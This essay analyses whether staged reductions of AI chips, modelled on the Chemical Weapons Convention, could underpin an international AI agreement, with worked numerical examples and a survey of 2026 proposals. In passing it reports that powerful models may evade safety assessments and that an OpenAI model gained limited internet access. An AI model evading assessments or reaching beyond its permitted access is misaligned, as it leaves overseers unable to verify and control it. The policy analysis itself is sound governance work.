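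Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the data centres for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

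Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 10,000 would reach it in little more than a day, and in four months they could complete a run a hundred times the limit. A state could therefore gain a serious advantage by hiding a small share of its chips.

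The draft also has weaker challenge inspections than the Convention. The draft's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, has to approve each inspection by consensus. The draft would therefore let either country block an inspection on its own territory, whereas under the Convention the inspected state has no say.

### Data-centre power

Electricity is easy to meter, and a megawatt is the same everywhere. Large consumers are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large AI data centre. Inspectors might still have to visit the smelters to check that nobody was using one to house chips.

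But newer chips do more work per watt. A state that halved its power use while installing chips twice as efficient would lose no computing capacity. It could also reconnect a data centre it had taken off the grid. Cutting the power is a good way to enforce a pause, because it takes effect immediately, but it destroys nothing. Power use is more useful for checking a declaration of chips than as the quantity to reduce.

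### The size of training runs

A limit on AI training can be set in operations per run. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any other run above 10^22. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

States could lower such a limit in steps. Like the ceiling in tons in the 1989 outline of the order of destruction, it would affect the largest developers first. But a state that obeyed the limit for five years would still have all its chips and could break the limit at any time afterward. The limit would also need constant revision as methods improved. Inspectors could catch a forbidden run only by monitoring the chips, so they would still need the register of chips.

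### Model weights

Weights are the closest equivalent to nerve agent, because they are the finished product, but they are also the worst fit for a schedule of destruction. To hide 500 tons of nerve agent, Large would need a depot, guards and production records that matched its false declaration. Copying a file leaves no gap in an inventory, so a state could erase every declared copy of a model in front of inspectors and keep another on a portable drive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up only two terabytes. Even if the state erased the last copy, it could train the model again if it still had the chips, the code and the data.

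Weights also lack a fair unit of measurement, because a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had openly released the weights of many of them. The draft accepts that people will go on using these released models, and limits only their further training.

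A hidden model still needs chips to run, so a limit on chips would restrict its use. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up work on superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, which makes it riskier to leave existing weights out of an agreement.

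### Researchers and their methods

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. A government could count them, but a head count would give a critical researcher the same weight as a replaceable one. The government could also move them to other work, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But they would keep their knowledge and could return to their old work if the agreement collapsed.

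Methods are even harder to take back once published. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven on its own. A state also cannot easily prove that it is not using a method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that a rule requiring developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data would be moderately easy to follow but harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could itself guide evaders.

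The MIRI draft relies on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies to find secret research, on the expectation that they would notice a large project. But according to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people and remained secret from its start in 1973 until a scientist defected in 1989. The treaty it violated had no inspections, so an AI agreement with inspectors might do better. A small group working with ordinary computers would be much harder to find than a large project.

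An agreement could not sensibly require a state to eliminate 45 per cent of its knowledge by a given year. But it could ban certain research, and would probably have to, because better methods would otherwise make every limit on chips less effective.

| Candidate | Can states declare and count it? | Is there a fair unit? | Is destruction irreversible? | Can inspectors find a hidden reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
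| AI chips | Yes | Operations per second, if methods stand still | Yes | Large sites, but perhaps not small ones |
| Data-centre power | Yes | Megawatts, if efficiency stands still | No | Above about 10 megawatts |
| Size of training runs | Only by monitoring chips | Number of operations, if methods stand still | There is nothing to destroy | Only by finding the chips |
| Model weights | Models, but not copies | No | No | Very unlikely |
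| Researchers and methods | Researchers, but not methods | No | No | Sometimes, through informants |

### Chips as production plants

Chips are the best candidate for an AI schedule to reduce, but they resemble the plants that made chemical weapons more than the weapons themselves. The H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can work, much as the Convention measures a plant by how much it could produce in a year. The Convention's rule for plants, which combined quick closure with staged cuts in capacity, is therefore a closer model than its better-known percentages for destroying stockpiles.

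The MIRI draft has an equivalent of closing chemical weapons plants. If inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. Scher and colleagues also cite the 97 chemical weapons plants declared under the Convention as a precedent for declaring groups of chips, but they do not use the staged destruction of those plants as a model.

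The comparison has limits. A reopened chemical plant would need weeks to produce a significant stock, and would then need munitions to fill. A data centre can resume training as soon as the power returns, and can run the finished model on the same chips. Closure alone therefore gives other states less warning of a restart, so the later stage, when the capacity is destroyed, matters more than it did for chemical plants.

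The factories that make chips are one step earlier in the supply chain. The MIRI draft is stricter about the sale of chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a state could join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. If a schedule covered chips but not these factories, states could replace the chips they destroyed.

### Chips in lawful use

Chemical weapons had no peaceful use, but most AI chips do lawful work, and the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that uses half its computing capacity to develop more capable models and 5 per cent for safety research, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. These shares are assumptions, but they illustrate how one company can divide its chips among different uses.

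A schedule that counted every chip would reduce the computing available for medical research and office software as well as for developing dangerous models. Counting only the chips used for development would avoid this, but would let a state comply without destroying anything. A state that had 100,000 chips and used half of them for development could meet a 50 per cent cut by moving 25,000 chips from development to serving customers, and it would still have all 100,000.

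Scher and colleagues suggest making such a change harder to reverse by connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so the chips could run models for customers but not train a large one. The owner could replace the cables, however, so inspectors would have to keep watching.

Destroying chips would also cost their owners far more than giving up unwanted weapons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a million would have cost roughly $31 billion. The United States expected to spend a similar sum on getting rid of its chemical weapons, but it no longer wanted them. Companies would lose equipment that earns them money, and governments might have to compensate them.

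For these reasons, an AI schedule would probably end at a permitted level well above zero. The choice between equal percentages and levelling out would therefore matter more than it did for chemical weapons. Under the Convention, Large and Small became equal when both reached zero, but if two states each cut their chips by 80 per cent and stopped there, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same.

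### What the proposals schedule

The published proposals mostly consist of caps, pauses and monitoring. In the MIRI draft, the limits on training take effect at once and do not tighten on a fixed timetable. They would partly achieve levelling out, because the same limit would apply to every country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. But each country could keep its chips, under supervision, so a country with many more chips than the others would still have an advantage if the agreement broke down.

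The authors considered destroying existing chips. If states also dismantled the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, which would give others much more time to react. The authors decided against destroying chips because they think inspectors can monitor them well enough and because the chips have valuable uses. Their confidence in monitoring seems optimistic, given how many chips have no known owner. The draft requires a state to give up all its large groups of chips only if it withdraws from the agreement, in which case it must hand them over or disable them during its 12 months' notice.

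The draft does discuss two kinds of stages. Its commentary suggests that states could declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. West Germany and Italy also wanted to start with the largest stockpiles, but the draft's order applies only to registration. Starting with the largest sites would give inspectors time to expand their work, but it would also give states more time to hide smaller ones. An appendix describes a longer path in which the United States and China begin with voluntary disclosure and gradually accept stricter commitments. These stages add restrictions but do not set percentages for reducing anything.

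Other proposals follow a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technical measures in eight of them. Seven include a register of where chips are, but only the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) include caps on chip production. The comparison has no category for staged reductions of existing chips, although a broad comparison could miss a clause in an individual proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to states outside it. The paper names the OPCW as a possible model, but the agreement's rules concern access and tracking.

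The MIRI draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention on declared plants, transfers, challenge inspections, disputes, amendments and withdrawal, but not on the order of destruction. This is probably because the draft aims to keep superintelligence from ever existing, so there would be no stockpile to eliminate. Its precedents for limits below current levels are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 on nuclear weapons.

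A pause in AI development that doesn't limit chips can become harder to sustain over time. Gan examines Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In Gan's model, computing capacity doubles every six months even during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could advance. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to about 32 months, still far short of Plan A's five years. The figures depend on assumed costs and growth rates, but the mechanism is plausible, and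 holding computing capacity constant during the pause would remove it.

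## A staged AI timetable worked through

Suppose three parties agree to reduce their AI chips in stages. Large has 70 units, Middle has 30 and Small has 5, where one unit is 100,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are invented and do not describe real countries. Unless stated otherwise, all three declare their chips honestly.

### Equal percentages or a common level

One option is to copy the Convention's milestones for Category 1 up to the end of the seventh year, by which time each party would have destroyed 45 per cent of its chips. The example ends there because an AI schedule would probably stop above zero. The other option is to level out at 5 units over five years. Large would destroy (70 − 5) / 5 = 13 units a year under the West German and Italian formula, while Middle would destroy 5 and Small none.

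| Units left (Large / Middle / Small) | Convention's percentages | Levelling out at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 / 30 / 5 | 70 / 30 / 5 |
| End of year 1 | 70 / 30 / 5 | 57 / 25 / 5 |
| End of year 3 | 69.3 / 29.7 / 4.95 | 31 / 15 / 5 |
| End of year 5 | 56 / 24 / 4 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| End of year 7 | 38.5 / 16.5 / 2.75 | 5 / 5 / 5 |

Large would prefer the percentages, because it would keep two-thirds of all the chips and 14 times as many as Small. Middle could probably accept them too, because it would be 22 units behind Large instead of 40, and still well ahead of Small. Small has the most to lose if training a competitive model takes some minimum number of chips. If the minimum were 4 units, Small would be unable to train one after the fifth year, while the other two still could.

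Levelling out would suit Small, which would give up nothing and end up equal to the others. Middle would catch up with Large but lose its six-to-one lead over Small, so its view would depend on which of them it feared more.

Large would have good reasons to refuse. It would have to destroy 93 per cent of its chips, worth about $200 billion at 2025 prices, and would go from having twice as many chips as the other two combined to having half as many. Cheating would also become more dangerous. If Middle declared only 25 of its 30 units and hid the other five, it would have 10 units after levelling out, twice as many as Large. Under the percentages, the same deception would leave Middle with 18.75 units after seven years, less than half of Large's 38.5.

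The United States takes a similar view to Large's. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American AI companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Levelling out would require the United States to give up the advantage that these controls protect.

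### Better methods during the schedule

At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips can do three times as much each year. After seven years, a party that had met the Convention's milestones would still have 55 per cent of its chips, and these could do about 1,200 times as much as the full stock could at the start (0.55 × 3^7).

With this 1,200-fold increase, the party could train a model as good as today's in a tiny fraction of the time, or put far more effective computation into a better one, but its models would not be 1,200 times as capable. The milestones would slow it down only slightly, since it would have reached about 2,200 times the original stock if it had kept all its chips.

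The result depends heavily on the yearly efficiency gain, because the gain compounds. If a party keeps a fraction r of its chips each year and efficiency grows by a factor g, its effective capacity is multiplied by r × g. Capacity stays constant when r = 1/g, so holding it level requires cutting a fraction 1 − 1/g of the chips each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Work done by 55 per cent of the chips in year 7, compared with the original stock | Yearly cut needed to stand still |
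|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 times | 33 per cent |
| 2 times | 70 times | 50 per cent |
| 3 times | 1,200 times | 67 per cent |
| 5 times | 43,000 times | 80 per cent |
| 9 times | 2.6 million times | 89 per cent |

Nobody can know which row will apply over the next seven years. Progress also comes in jumps, as the sevenfold gain from the transformer showed, and recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding progress up. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). This finding covers only one company's models and does not measure efficiency directly. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, efficiency would triple in six months and grow ninefold in a year.

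Even in the lowest row, the Convention's percentages would not hold capacity at its starting level. At a tripling each year, Large would have to cut from 70 units to 23 in the first year and to 8 in the second to keep capacity level. After seven years it would have about 3,200 of its seven million chips left, which would leave almost nothing for medicine, science or office software.

Levelling out requires much larger cuts than the percentages do, but it is also insufficient. At the end of the fifth year, each party's 5 units would do the work of 1,215 original units. That is 17 times what Large had at the start and 243 times what Small had.

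### How far fewer chips would slow research

These calculations assume that methods improve at the same pace however many chips remain. That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and so do the AI systems that help them.

Suppose research slows in exact proportion to the number of chips, so that a party with half its chips takes twice as long to triple the efficiency of its methods. Under the Convention's percentages, with even cuts between milestones, methods would advance in seven years by about as much as they otherwise would in 6.1. The slowdown is small because most of the cuts come late. After seven years, the remaining chips would do the work of about 465 times the original stock, instead of 1,200 times.

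Earlier cuts make a much bigger difference. On the same assumption, levelling out would give Large only 2.7 years' worth of progress in five years. Its effective capacity would rise to nearly five times the starting level in the third year, then fall to about 1.4 times by the end of the fifth. This small net gain is the best argument for cutting deeply and early.

But the assumption is generous. Researchers could run smaller experiments, and one party could adopt methods that another had published. A party could also protect its research by cutting other uses first. In Gan's example, customers use 45 per cent of a company's computing capacity. If Large divided its chips the same way, it could meet the seventh-year milestone by cutting off all its customers, without giving up any research chips. It would lose much revenue, so a government would probably do this only if it thought the race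 was worth the cost. To prevent this, an agreement would need a separate percentage for research chips, with inspectors to check how each party used the rest.

### Using a lead before the first milestone

The Convention let states keep 99 per cent of their Category 1 weapons for three years. The whole AI contest may be shorter than that. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical commentary, cites the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei also thinks that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, a process developers call recursive self-improvement.

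Large could therefore use the three years to train the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent. Destroying chips afterwards would not erase the model, and Large could run it on the remaining chips. Middle would know this and have a reason to hurry too, so a slow schedule could start a race to train such a model before the first cut.

An AI schedule need not start slowly, because chips do not need the special destruction plants that made a slow start necessary for chemical weapons. An AI agreement could also stop large training runs on the first day, as the Convention stopped production. This answers most of the objection, although it would not remove any lead that Large already had when it signed.

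### Delays when months matter

Long delays by some states in destroying their chemical weapons did not lead any other possessor state to keep its own, but a much shorter delay could matter in AI. Amodei described a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" because the company's competitors are so close.

Suppose Large is six months late with its first cut under the levelling rule. Middle has come down to 25 units, and Large still has 70 instead of 57. Large's 13 overdue units equal more than half of Middle's remaining units. In theory, those 13 units could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 13 minutes. Even if a cluster that large ran far less efficiently, Large would have time for hundreds of such runs before it caught up with the schedule.

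The Convention's procedure would be too slow for a staged AI timetable. Two of its 90-day reporting periods would take half a year, which by Amodei's estimate could be the whole American lead.

A good answer is to set separate deadlines for ending use and for destruction. Large would have to switch off the 13 units on the due date, while inspectors watched, but could take longer to crush them. An honest delay would then be much less dangerous, because the overdue chips would be idle. But inspectors would already have to be on site and able to detect a restart within hours or days.

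Doubts about inspection can also cause violations. Baker argues that weak verification makes parties less afraid of being caught and less likely to be stopped, and gives them a reason to break the agreement before others do. In the example, Middle might keep its chips running simply because it could not tell whether Large had switched off its own.

### Rebuilding after a breakdown

If the agreement collapsed, the parties would start to rebuild. If their computing capacity doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, Large could go from 38.5 units back to 70 in about five months, and from 5 units back to 70 in just under two years. Deeper cuts would therefore give the others more time. But even if stocks were equal, a party with chip factories, or with allies that have them, could rebuild much faster than one without.

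If Large has the better factories, this gives it a reason to dislike levelling out somewhat less. The United States is arguably in that position. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of advanced chips. Middle would draw the opposite conclusion and might insist that the agreement also limit production.

Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the factories too could stretch rebuilding to a decade or more. But that would also stop the supply of chips for peaceful uses, so the parties would more likely keep some factories under inspection. A state that withdrew could then seize or restart them.

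Past agreements have sometimes held for a while after one party stepped back. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran kept complying with the 2015 nuclear deal for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in February 2023. Both countries said they would still respect its numerical limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. Such a promise would offer less assurance in AI, where a few unmonitored months could be enough to train a new model.

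Better methods make rebuilding less important. If efficiency has tripled every year for five years, Large's remaining 5 units can do more than its original 70 could. Large would not need to rebuild anything before training a dangerous model, so preventing that would depend mainly on limits on research and training.

### States outside the agreement

An AI agreement could also leave its members behind a state that never joined. Suppose an outsider starts with 2 units and doubles them every year. Under the levelling rule, it overtakes Middle in the third year and Large in the fourth. By the end of the fifth year it has 64 units, and the three parties have 15 between them. Under the percentages, it overtakes Large only a year later, in the fifth year.

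According to Baker, states outside an agreement would have to be cautious enough, far enough behind, deterred or otherwise blocked from harmful development. Blocking is the best option for most of them, because so few companies make advanced chips. The parties could refuse to sell to outsiders, as Bush wanted members of the Convention to withhold materials for chemical weapons. An outsider that could not buy chips would find it very hard to double its stock every year.

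This reply fails if the outsider is the United States or China. The United States leads in AI and China is building its own chip industry, so each could probably continue without the other's consent. A reduction schedule would therefore need both countries from the start. The Convention could enter into force without Russia because states outside it could not triple the effectiveness of their chemical weapons every year.

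### Halting before reducing

One fix is to stop development first and negotiate the reductions afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

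Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. His first reason is a serious objection to a pause by one country, and Lifland's plan initially involves a risk of that kind. The objection is much weaker if both countries pause and inspect each other.

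A halt solves the problem of the first milestone, since nobody can use the waiting time to train a better model. It also makes later delays less dangerous. But efficiency would continue to improve unless the halt also covered research on methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than large training runs.

### Short phases and moving thresholds

Shorter phases would reduce the damage from any single delay. If Large cut 3.25 units every quarter instead of 13 every year, a missed step would leave it with 3.25 units too many. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by about 32 per cent in a quarter, so the parties could also correct the schedule before the gains built up. Inspectors would have to certify four times as many steps, but this is realistic because chips are easy to destroy.

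The limits could also change. Baker suggests updating any limit on training computation so that it keeps covering high-risk development as methods improve. To keep pace with a yearly tripling in efficiency, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years it would be below 10^22, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. By then the limit would cover many small runs that pose no danger, and a university might need an inspector's permission for ordinary research.

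A limit on what models can do avoids this problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power. A regulator could block the training or release of a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. A single threshold for all states would work a little like levelling out, because the leading state would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up.

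But a regulator can fully test a model only after a developer has at least partly trained it, and by then the weights exist. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* also notes that powerful models may evade assessments. Governments would also have to agree on the tests, which could cause the same kind of dispute as the toxicity coefficients for chemical weapons did. Thresholds are probably still a better main limit than a fixed number of chips, because they stay effective when methods improve.

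### Large holders first, in smaller steps

The parties could combine these repairs. On the first day, all three would stop large training runs and the delivery of new chips. Large would then destroy 5 units a quarter for two years, until it had the same 30 units as Middle. After that, Large and Middle would each destroy 2.5 units a quarter for two and a half years, until each had 5 units. Inspectors would certify each step before the next one began, and chips due for destruction would stay switched off.

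| End of | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Year 1 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Year 3 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Year 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle of year 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Middle would find this easier to accept than the original levelling rule, because it would not have to destroy anything until Large had come down to Middle's level. Large would have less reason to fear being overtaken partway through its reductions, since the halt would already prevent Middle from using its chips to do so. The certification rule could hold up everyone, as France's 1985 plan could have done. But a stalled schedule would leave the parties under a halt, which is much safer than a race.

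Large would still have to give up 40 units before Middle gave up any. It might do so if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared Middle. If it mainly feared Middle, changing the order of the steps probably wouldn't persuade it. It might then accept a smaller cut, for example to 45 units, which would leave it with 50% more chips than Middle.

The chip cuts would support the halt but could not replace it. If the work each unit could do tripled every year, Large's 30 units at the end of the second year could do nearly four times the work of its original stock, so the halt would have to prevent their use for training. The cuts would matter most if a party broke the halt, because with fewer chips it could do less before the others noticed.

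### Dialogue, accord and voluntary pauses

None of the main measures that governments and companies had announced by early December 2026 contains a reduction schedule. The United States and China set up a dialogue in September "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At that meeting, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that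 neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

These steps could still be useful preparation. Baker found that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Shared testing methods might be a similar beginning for AI, although the dialogue does not yet include inspections. Trump has shown little interest in going further. He told a summit of Pacific countries in November that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

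The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary promise by leading AI companies to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord therefore could not bind an American company to a schedule, let alone a Chinese one.

Companies have also paused work on their own. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October after fixing security weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress. Neither company gave up any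 chips. A company that pauses alone also has to watch its competitors, a problem that an order of destruction tries to solve for states.

The calls to slow down are more ambitious, but they concern the speed of progress, not reductions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

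Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models remain once full recursive self-improvement begins, as he assumes for the sake of argument, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days in total, while a 90-day wait for each generation would add about 18 months. The longer wait could give inspectors and researchers useful time. But a fixed wait does not limit how much each generation improves, and it would help little if only American companies observed it.

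OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford the rules. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, but Amodei would apply the rules only to the most advanced developers. An order that made the largest holders cut first would also put most of the burden on the companies that Sacks thinks the rules would protect.

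Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and says any agreement must deal with the risk of secret violations. China would then be in Middle's position, except that Large would also be trying to keep it from buying more chips. Accepting limits on those terms would mean agreeing to stay behind, so China would probably ask the United States to loosen its export controls or make its cuts first.
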